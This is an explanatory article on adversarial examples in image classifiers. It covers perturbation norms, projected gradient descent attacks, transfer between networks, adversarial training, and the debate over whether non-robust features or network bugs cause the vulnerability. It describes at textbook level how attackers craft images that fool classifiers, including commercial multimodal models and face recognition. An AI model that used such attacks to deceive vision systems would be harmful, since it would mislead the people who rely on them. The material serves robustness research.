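# Why adversarial examples exist: predictive features in the data or flaws in the network

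## Adversarial images and the question they raise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual examples are photographs. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a photograph of a peacock that a neural network classifies correctly, along with three altered copies that look the same to the eye. The network labels the copies as a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster. Experiments suggest that all convolutional networks, a very common type of image-processing network, have this weakness for almost any image.

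Researchers have known about adversarial images since 2013 and still disagree about the cause. Some think the faint pattern that makes a network label a peacock as a scorpion is correlated with scorpions in the data, and that people don't notice it. Others think the fault lies in the network, in its near-linear behaviour, its architecture, its training, or the way it packs many features into few dimensions. The answer matters for understanding what a network learns when it learns to recognise objects, and how closely its processing resembles human vision.

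### Pixels, gradients and budgets

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores using its weights, often millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Each colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection, has 32 by 32 pixels and is stored as 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels for each colour, so one level is a step of 1/255 on this scale.

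The gradient shows which pixel changes alter the answer. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which a score rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. An attacker uses the same calculus as training, but changes the image instead of the weights.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the gradient of the wrong class's lead over the right one is (3, −4). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the lead, and darkening the second by 0.01 adds 0.04. The attacker's total change to the image is called the perturbation, and the largest perturbation allowed is the perturbation budget, written ε.

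The size of a change depends on the choice of norm. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the straight-line length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a max-norm budget of 0.1, the attacker's best change moves both pixels by the full amount, (0.1, −0.1), for a gain of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. That change has a Euclidean length of about 0.14, which exceeds a Euclidean budget of 0.1. Under the Euclidean budget, the best change is (0.06, −0.08), which is parallel to the gradient and gives a gain of 0.5.

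The two measures differ much more on real images. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has a max norm of about 0.03 and a Euclidean length of 1.74. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives a reason to prefer the max norm, using handwritten digits on the 0-to-1 scale. The closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, had a Euclidean distance of 2.83, while random noise that left a 4 readable had a length of 4.8. A Euclidean limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore let an attacker turn one digit into another. In the max norm, the noise is smaller than the distance between the closest pair, at 0.3 compared with 0.76.

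A real network's gradient changes as the image changes, so attackers work in small steps. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes the gradient, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that helps the attack, returns any value outside the budget to the nearest limit, and repeats from the new image. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, took ten steps of 2/255 within a max-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, succeeded 99.6% of the time against an ordinary network. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, is easier but of little use to an intruder at a door with face recognition, who needs the system to return the name of someone with access.

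### The findings of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), though Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier that year. Szegedy's team looked for the smallest perturbation, in the Euclidean norm, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. They could not find the exact minimum, so they used an approximate search, which found a perturbation for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading network of the time for the large photograph collection ImageNet, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 (root mean square per pixel value), less than two brightness levels.

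The researchers had expected the details of adversarial perturbations to depend on the particular training run, because training starts from random weights and two runs end with different ones. To test this, they tried the images on other networks. An adversarial example is said to transfer when it succeeds against a model it was not made for.

The tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Images made to mislead a network with two layers of 200 units also misled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise never misled the smaller network. The images misled a network with a quite different design, based on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input), only 2.7% of the time.

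Szegedy and colleagues then trained networks on separate halves of the 60,000 training digits. At minimum strength, perturbations made for one half's network rarely fooled the other half's network, causing an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for similar random noise. When they strengthened the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel value, the error rate on the other half's network rose to 43%, while noise of that strength produced only 2.7%.

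Later attackers did much better by targeting several networks at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a fifth network correctly classified at most 6% of images made to fool four others. The changes to the images were larger, though, at around 17 brightness levels.

### Why transfer is the puzzle

A network with millions of weights, fitted to a limited set of images, will surely behave oddly on some inputs, but unrelated flaws in different networks should not coincide. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and two random directions in a 784-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04. If each network had its own arbitrary weak direction, changing an image along one network's weak direction would barely move it along another's.

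*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that when different networks misclassify the same adversarial image, they often give it the same wrong label, and that neither overfitting nor extreme nonlinearity readily explains this.

So the networks must have something in common, but transfer alone does not show what it is. They may have learned the same pattern in the data, since the two halves of MNIST come from the same source, or they may share a defect, since both learned by the same method. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to establish which it is and account for why transfer is so often incomplete.

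### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training fits the weights to labelled images with no adversary involved: it lowers the average loss, a number that measures how badly the scores match the correct labels. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the loop. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

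where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, usually a few gradient steps. The outer minimisation is ordinary learning on whatever images the attack has just produced.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version of adversarial training on MNIST, using a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method with a max-norm budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Training reduced the network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network still misclassified a digit, it assigned the wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%.

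Adversarial training remains the main defence, but it is incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% under attack at a max norm of 8/255, while the best model without such training reaches 99.5% on clean images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, the strongest of which scores 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack at 4/255. Commercial systems that keep their weights secret are also vulnerable, because adversarial images made on public models can transfer to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports successful attacks of this kind, and in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) models from OpenAI, Google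 and Anthropic all described a doctored picture of a dog as a collection of tools.

### What counts as a mistake

All these percentages measure mistakes, but it is not obvious what counts as a mistake on an image that no camera took. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", concedes that the field has no agreed definition. He prefers to define it as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and he does not require the change to be small. A phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies if the photographer looked for a setting that would fool the model. The dispute about causes mostly concerns the narrower case of small perturbations.

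A definition of adversarial examples should leave open whether they can fool people, because that is a question for experiment. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) explains why two tempting definitions fail to do this. One defines an adversarial example as an image on which the model departs from human judgement. Human answers would then be correct by definition, so no image could ever fool a person. The other requires the change to the image to be imperceptible. But a change that altered a person's answer would have altered what that person perceived, so this definition also rules out fooling people.

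The standard is therefore the correct answer, whoever gives it. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the correct label for a photograph is harder to establish. Elsayed and colleagues use a working rule that a model errs on an adversarial image if its answer differs from the label people gave the clean original. This rule avoids labelling the attacked images by hand, but it assumes that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. The assumption fails if the perturbation limit is large enough. With a max norm of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every picture uniform grey, so the original label no longer applies.

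Within sensible budgets, the rule seems to pick out real errors. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task in which the true boundary between the classes was known. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the attacker had to stay on the manifold, roughly the set of images the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared.

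*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) makes a more ambitious proposal, defining an adversarial example as a small change to causally irrelevant features that nevertheless shifts the prediction. Applying this definition to photographs would require a causal model of what makes something a picture of a cat. The definition also doesn't settle whether the changed features are predictive, because a causally irrelevant feature can still predict the label. For example, a lawn does not make an animal a dog, but almost all the pictures with large lawns in Elsayed and colleagues' set of cats and dogs showed dogs, so the researchers removed them.

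### Useless sensitivity or useful pattern

The main disagreement is about that gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claimed that networks rely on patterns that predict the correct label on new images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) framed the issue as whether networks are only sensitive to these patterns or rely on them.

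Suppose a small perturbation makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat. In the case of mere sensitivity, the network gives a large weight to a quantity that doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs in natural images, perhaps because of a coincidence in its training set. The attacker changes the network's answer by slightly changing that quantity, so the perturbation has nothing to do with cats. This is a bug, meaning a sensitivity of one trained network that reflects no useful pattern in the data. In the case of reliance, the quantity does help distinguish cats from dogs in pictures outside the training set, and the attacker changes it to indicate a cat. The perturbation then contains some real but weak evidence of a cat.

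The two explanations call for different remedies. If adversarial examples come from bugs, they should become rarer as training improves, for instance with less overfitting. If they come from useful patterns in the data, standard training won't remove them, because it reinforces any pattern that raises accuracy, whether or not people can see it. Training has to be changed to discourage the network from using these patterns, which may lower its accuracy. Useful patterns also offer a simple explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks that learn the same task pick up similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one will often reverse it for another. If bugs are the cause, transfer needs a separate explanation, such as a defect that the training method produces every time.

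The same network can have both kinds of adversarial examples, those that exploit predictive features in the data and those that exploit flaws in the network. Engstrom and colleagues state that they did not claim adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the two kinds as separate populations and sets out to measure how common each is. Researchers still dispute how much of the vulnerability of ordinary networks comes from each.

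## What a non-robust feature is

To argue that networks rely on fragile but predictive patterns, Ilyas and colleagues first had to define them. Their definitions adapt a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) and cover the simplest case, where there are two classes and the label $y$ is +1 or −1.

### The definitions

A feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or compute a weighted sum of pixel values that means nothing to a person. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data distribution $D$, the source of both training and test images.

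A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label and negative when it has the opposite sign. If the two classes are equally common, its average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label. A feature with a negative correlation becomes useful when its sign is flipped.

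A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those with Euclidean length at most ε. "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. The attacker knows the label and can choose a different perturbation for each image.

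A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Under attack, it points to the wrong class on average. A feature that keeps only a little of its correlation with the label under attack still counts as robust.

The definition has to be reworded when there are more than two classes. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) call a feature for one class non-robust if it correlates with a different class after an attack. Their attack raises the whole network's loss as much as possible within a max-norm limit of 4/255. Whether a feature counts as non-robust therefore depends on the network that contains it, whereas Ilyas and colleagues test each feature against the perturbation that is worst for that feature.

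A feature that is useful on one distribution may not be useful on another. On a set of tissue images, Mouton and colleagues' ordinary network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) of 88.55%, compared with 76.08% for an adversarially trained network. On test images degraded by noise, blur, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's larger fall to non-robust features that helped on the original images but not on the degraded ones.

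Usefulness is also an average, so a useful feature can be wrong about individual images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 2,140. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 corrected the ordinary network's answer on up to 31.8% of them, which suggests that the detail had misled it. The full 2,140 probably overstates how often this happens, since any two imperfect networks disagree on some images.

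### Why standard training has no reason to prefer robust features

In this framework a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight $w_f$, and answers with the sign of the total:

$$C(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big),$$

where $b$ is a constant. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the class scores. The simplest loss for training such a classifier is

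$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big]\;=\;-\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,].$$

This loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$. Raising the weight on a useful feature lowers the loss, whether or not a small perturbation could reverse that feature. The losses researchers use in practice also account for overlap between features, but they too depend only on the values of $f$ at the training images. Only the adversarial loss includes the value at $x+\delta$, which determines whether a feature is robust. A training method may still favour some features for reasons outside the loss.

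### An example with two features

Suppose we measure two numbers from each image. The first might describe a coarse property such as overall shape, and the second a faint texture. In the class labelled +1, the first number averages 1 and the second averages 0.1. In the class labelled −1, the averages are −1 and −0.1. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, each following a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

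The second number is small but reliable. Its average is two standard deviations from zero, while the first number's average is only one. The best linear classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. For an image in the positive class, the weighted score averages 1 + 4 = 5, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so it has the right sign 98.7% of the time.

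If an attacker can change the pair of numbers by a Euclidean distance of 0.2, the most damaging change is directly against the weights, which lowers the score by 0.2 × √(1² + 40²), or about 8. The average score drops from 5 to −3, and accuracy falls to 9%. Nearly all of the change goes into the second number, which moves from about 0.1 to −0.1, the typical value for the other class. A classifier that uses only the first number is less accurate without an attack but loses little accuracy under attack, because the attacker can only lower that number's average from 1 to 0.8.

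| Classifier | Correlation with label | Correlation under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number only | 0.71 | 0.57 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Second number only | 0.89 | −0.89 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, with weights (1, 40) | 0.91 | −0.55 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

The second number is a useful, non-robust feature. Anyone who wanted the highest accuracy on unaltered images would rely on it heavily.

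In a photograph, a fragile signal may be spread over thousands of pixels. Tsipras and colleagues modelled this with one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak ones. Each weak feature has a variance of 1 and a mean of η in the direction of the label. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one is right only 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 (in the max norm) moves the mean of that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

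Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier on this distribution with an error rate of at most $\delta$ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most $p\delta/(1-p)$ under a max-norm attack of 2η or more. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution. Adversarial examples also transfer in this setting, because classifiers trained on separate samples all rely on the same weak features.

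Non-robust features do not always force this trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training instead produces an accurate but fragile classifier, which also uses a predictive coordinate that the attacker can change. Adversarial training produces the perfectly robust classifier without losing accuracy.

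### The two-Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a general version of the two-number example, with any number of dimensions. The positive class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The negative class has the same shape around $-\mu$. Standard training estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable. The resulting classifier labels a point $x$ by the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

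The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences in units of the data's spread. In the two-number example, a step of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the first number and four standard deviations in the second. The attacker's budget limits Euclidean distance, which is 0.2 for both steps. In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a step that is short in Euclidean distance is long in Mahalanobis distance.

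The first theorem measures the cost of this mismatch. It gives the attacker no fixed budget and instead charges for longer perturbations at a rate $C$. The attack then increases the loss of the standard classifier by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $I$ is the identity matrix and "tr" adds up the diagonal entries. A direction with variance $s$ contributes $\big(Cs/(Cs-1)\big)^2-1$, which is tiny for wide directions and grows without limit as $s$ falls towards $1/C$. With $C$ = 500, the first number in the example contributes 0.004 and the second contributes 24. If the same total variance were split equally between the two, the sum would be only 0.016. An equal split is always the least vulnerable arrangement, because the data's distance and the Euclidean distance then agree up to scale.

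The theorem explains fragility, but it has two limits as an account of adversarial examples. Its attacker makes a point improbable for its own class by pushing it further from the class average, which does not necessarily move it towards the other class. The theorem also does not show that the fragile directions are useful. Its formula contains $\Sigma$ but not $\mu$, so a narrow direction adds the same vulnerability whether or not it helps to tell the classes apart.

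The second theorem describes adversarial training, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. For small enough budgets, adversarial training learns the true mean but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}.$$

The quantity $1/\lambda$ is zero when there is no attacker and tends to rise with the budget, so the learned distance is a blend of the data's distance and the Euclidean one. With $1/\lambda$ = 0.1, chosen for illustration, the variances in the example change from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.12. Adversarial training has made the classifier treat the second number as much noisier than it is, and the weights change from (1, 40) to about (1, 1). This classifier is 86% accurate without an attack and 79% accurate under one.

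Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks, displayed as pictures, match what people see in the image better than those of ordinary networks. A third theorem concerns gradients in the two-Gaussian model, where the standard classifier's gradient can point in a very different direction from the line that joins the two class averages. Adversarial training improves the alignment in the worst case. In the example, it shrinks the angle between the gradient and the line from 83° to about 40°.

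### A human choice of distance

Whether a feature is robust depends on its scale relative to the perturbation the attacker is allowed. Multiplying the second number by 20 makes its averages ±2 and its standard deviation 1. It still carries the same information, so it is just as predictive, and the best classifier is still right 98.7% of the time. But a Euclidean perturbation of 0.2 now barely affects it, so the feature has gone from non-robust to robust, and accuracy under attack is 97.9%.

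Whether a feature is useful depends only on the data, but whether it is robust also depends on the distance used to limit the attacker. Researchers use the Euclidean and max norms because changes that are small in those norms usually leave a picture looking the same to people. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Standard training gives a network images and labels, which do not indicate which changes people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues view adversarial training as a way to add this information as a prior, an assumption from outside the data about which features the network should use.

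The norms only roughly measure how similar two images look to people. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the right set of perturbations depends on the application, and that researchers have also studied rotations, shifts and smooth deformations. A slight rotation can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255 while leaving the object easy to recognize. A feature that is robust in the max norm may therefore fail under rotation, so a complete claim of robustness has to specify the perturbations.

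### Two objections to the definition

Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under it. Every robust feature also has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. On the 0-to-1 scale, every pixel value in a stored photograph is a multiple of 1/255. So, for example, given any robust feature, we can define a second function that equals it when all the pixel values are multiples of 1/255 and has the opposite sign otherwise. The two functions are identical on every stored photograph, so they are equally useful, but an attacker can reverse the second function's sign by changing one pixel by half a brightness level.

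No one expects a network to learn this function, but it counts as a feature because the definition admits every function from images to numbers. So it is trivial that useful, non-robust features exist. The substantial claim is that trained networks use them, and whether they do depends on the networks as well as the data. Nakkiran wants a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data distribution, not on a family of classifiers or a particular training sample, but knows of no satisfactory one. Engstrom and colleagues accept part of this point in their replies, agreeing that a dataset may contain useful, non-robust features that only certain architectures can learn.

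Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a different flaw by looking at linear features, of the form $a^{\top}x$ divided by its standard deviation. For these, the correlation under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}.$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness and the second is its fragility. $\|a\|_{\Sigma}$ is the standard deviation of $a^{\top}x$, and $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change $a^{\top}x$. Goh plotted both quantities for the principal directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The more fragile directions were also less useful, and no direction was clearly both useful and fragile, so Goh had to construct features that were.

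One of Goh's constructions adds up many weak, fragile features, as in the model by Tsipras and colleagues. The other mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. We can illustrate the second construction by adding a third number to the earlier example, pure noise with an average of zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature "first number plus ten times the third" has a correlation of 0.705 with the label, almost the same as the 0.707 of the first number alone. Under a Euclidean perturbation of 0.2, the correlation falls to −0.71.

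The definition classes this mixture as a useful, non-robust feature, but all its usefulness comes from a robust quantity, and nearly all its fragility comes from noise that carries no information about the class. An attack on it would therefore exploit a bug, so the definition fails in its purpose of separating the two explanations.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out. They perturbed each training image towards a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule, and labelled it as that class. If the original network had relied on mixtures, the perturbations would have changed only the useless part, and the robust part would still have indicated the original class. A new network trained on these images would then have learned to connect the robust part with the wrong label, and would have failed on ordinary test images.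 Instead, the new networks classified ordinary test images well above chance, which is good evidence that the perturbations carried some predictive information. This does not rule out that mixtures contribute to the vulnerability of ordinary networks, and Goh describes finding a concise definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

### What a better definition would need

A better definition would have to exclude functions that no network would learn. It would also have to require that the part of a feature an attack changes is the part that predicts the label. Later proposals each address one of these requirements.

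*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses the simplest restriction, counting only the units of a network's last layer before the output as features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) fixes the list of features in advance by using an artificial task in which the network has to reproduce its input and each input value is a feature. Neither restriction rules out mixtures in general, since a unit can combine a robust signal with fragile noise.

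Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, take their features from the theory of very wide networks. When such a network learns in tiny steps, its answer for a new image is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the training images. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and not on the data. An eigendecomposition of the matrix of similarities splits the answer into parts, and each part is a feature. They call a feature useful if its sign predicts the label more accurately than always guessing the more common class, and non-robust if an attack can reduce that accuracy to zero or close to it.

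On CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and aeroplanes, they found many useful but non-robust features, which looked random to people. Such networks tended to learn the robust features first. This is more direct evidence than the definition of Ilyas and colleagues could provide by itself, because the features are explicit parts of a classifier's answer. However, it applies to an idealised kind of network, and the features depend on the architecture and the training images, although the leading ones were similar across seven architectures. Keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

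Another weakness of the original definition is that it relies on averages. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) considers an alternative that compares whole distributions, in which a feature is non-robust if a perturbation can make its values in one class look like its values in the other. Suppose the class averages are 2.1ε apart. An attacker who moves each class by ε towards the other leaves a gap of 0.1ε, so the feature still passes a test based on averages, although the two classes now overlap almost completely. Conversely, if a feature is always near 0 in one class and near either −1 or +1 in the other, the averages can be equal even though no small perturbation makes the classes look alike.

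*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* keeps the original formulas but proposes a test of whether a given attack has changed a feature of the data. The test retrains the attacked network from several random starting points and measures how much the copies' average output changes between the original image and the adversarial one. It divides this change by the typical difference in output between natural images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies' output also shifts to the new class, and a result near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network. Most images probably fall in between.

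A second check gave a similar division. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images (with a max-norm budget of 16/255) kept their wrong label, while 85.7% of images designed not to transfer returned to the correct label. But retrained copies share an architecture and a training method as well as a data source, so a defect that the method produces every time would pass the main test as a feature. Requiring a feature to be useful under several learning methods, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes, would reduce this risk.

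## Networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether trained networks rely on useful, non-robust features by changing the training images while keeping the training method the same. In one experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set, and in another they tried to make those features the only ones a network could learn from.

### Removing the non-robust features

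Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter fragile features out of images, because nobody can list an image's features and delete the fragile ones individually. They treated the outputs of the network's last layer before the class scores as its features. For each training image in CIFAR-10, they picked a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to make its features match those of the first. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label.

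Suppose the first image shows a dog and the second a ship. The rebuilt picture has roughly the dog's value on every feature that the adversarially trained network uses. It should keep the ship's value on every other feature, which is uninformative because the second image was chosen without regard to the label. This assumes that matching one set of features does not change the others, but *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that some non-robust features survive the procedure.

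Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this robustified set without adversarial examples and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network as the filter. The attacks in the table are limited by Euclidean distance on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, where a limit of 0.25 amounts to about one brightness level per pixel value.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
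|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

After standard training on the robustified set, a network correctly classified nearly half of the attacked images at the smaller attack budget, compared with 4.5% after standard training on the originals. The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself produce robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not merely encode the filter network's weights.

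The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Under attack at the smaller budget, it correctly classified 77.3% of its own training images, 62.5% of test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test images. It therefore loses some robustness because the test images are unfamiliar and some because rebuilt images differ from photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps without lowering the 48.3% figure much, but later tests with stronger attacks found far less robustness.

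The pictures in the control tended to look like the random starting image, so one that looked like a ship might be labelled "dog". A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly. Unlike the next experiment, however, this one did not restrict the pixels to small changes.

### A dog labelled as a cat

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images. They then altered each image to make the network assign it a chosen target label. For example, a 100-step attack changes a photograph of a dog until the network classifies it as a cat. The altered photograph must stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the original for CIFAR-10, or 3 for the larger pictures of Restricted ImageNet (again on the 0-to-1 scale). It then goes into a new training set with the label "cat", although to a person it looks like a mislabelled picture of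 a dog.

The researchers did the same to every training image, trained a new network from scratch on the results, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They made two versions of the relabelled set. In the random version, they drew each target at random from all the classes, so the label is unrelated to what a person sees in the picture. In the fixed-rule version, they gave each image the label of the class that follows its own in the list. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet's animals into nine classes, beginning with dog, cat and frog, so every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat is labelled "frog".

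| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are kinds of dog. A network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each class supplied equally many test images. However, the fixed-rule set would not train a network to favour that answer, since the only images labelled "dog" in it are of insects.

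The fixed-rule result is more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content would call every real cat a frog and score close to zero. To see how much the new CIFAR-10 network had learned from visible content, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against test labels shifted by the same rule. It matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of images and the true labels on 43.7%.

They repeated the experiment, this time attacking an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of this size rarely change such a network's prediction, so they should add few features of the target class. When a new network was trained on the resulting images, its accuracy on the true labels fell to 5.8%, and it matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. Because the perturbations lacked strong non-robust features, the new network had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

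A further check used CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, in case the networks were tuned to the familiar test images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was 55% after training on the random set and 44% after training on the fixed-rule set.

### The inference to useful features

The argument from these accuracies to useful features has several steps:

1. Everything the new network learns about cats comes from the images labelled "cat".
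2. Apart from their perturbations, those images do not show what distinguishes cats. In the random set they show every class equally often, and in the fixed-rule set they show dogs.
3. Whatever the network learns that is true of cats must therefore come from the perturbations.
4. The test photographs contain no perturbations, and the network still recognises many of the cats.
5. So the perturbations contain some pattern that real photographs of cats also contain.
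6. The attack chose each perturbation to raise the first network's score for "cat", so the first network responds to that pattern too.

Engstrom and colleagues explain that if the perturbations exploited only bugs, the attack would make some useless quantity positive in every image it pushed towards "cat". A new network trained on these images could learn that positive means cat, but that rule would do no better than chance on real photographs.

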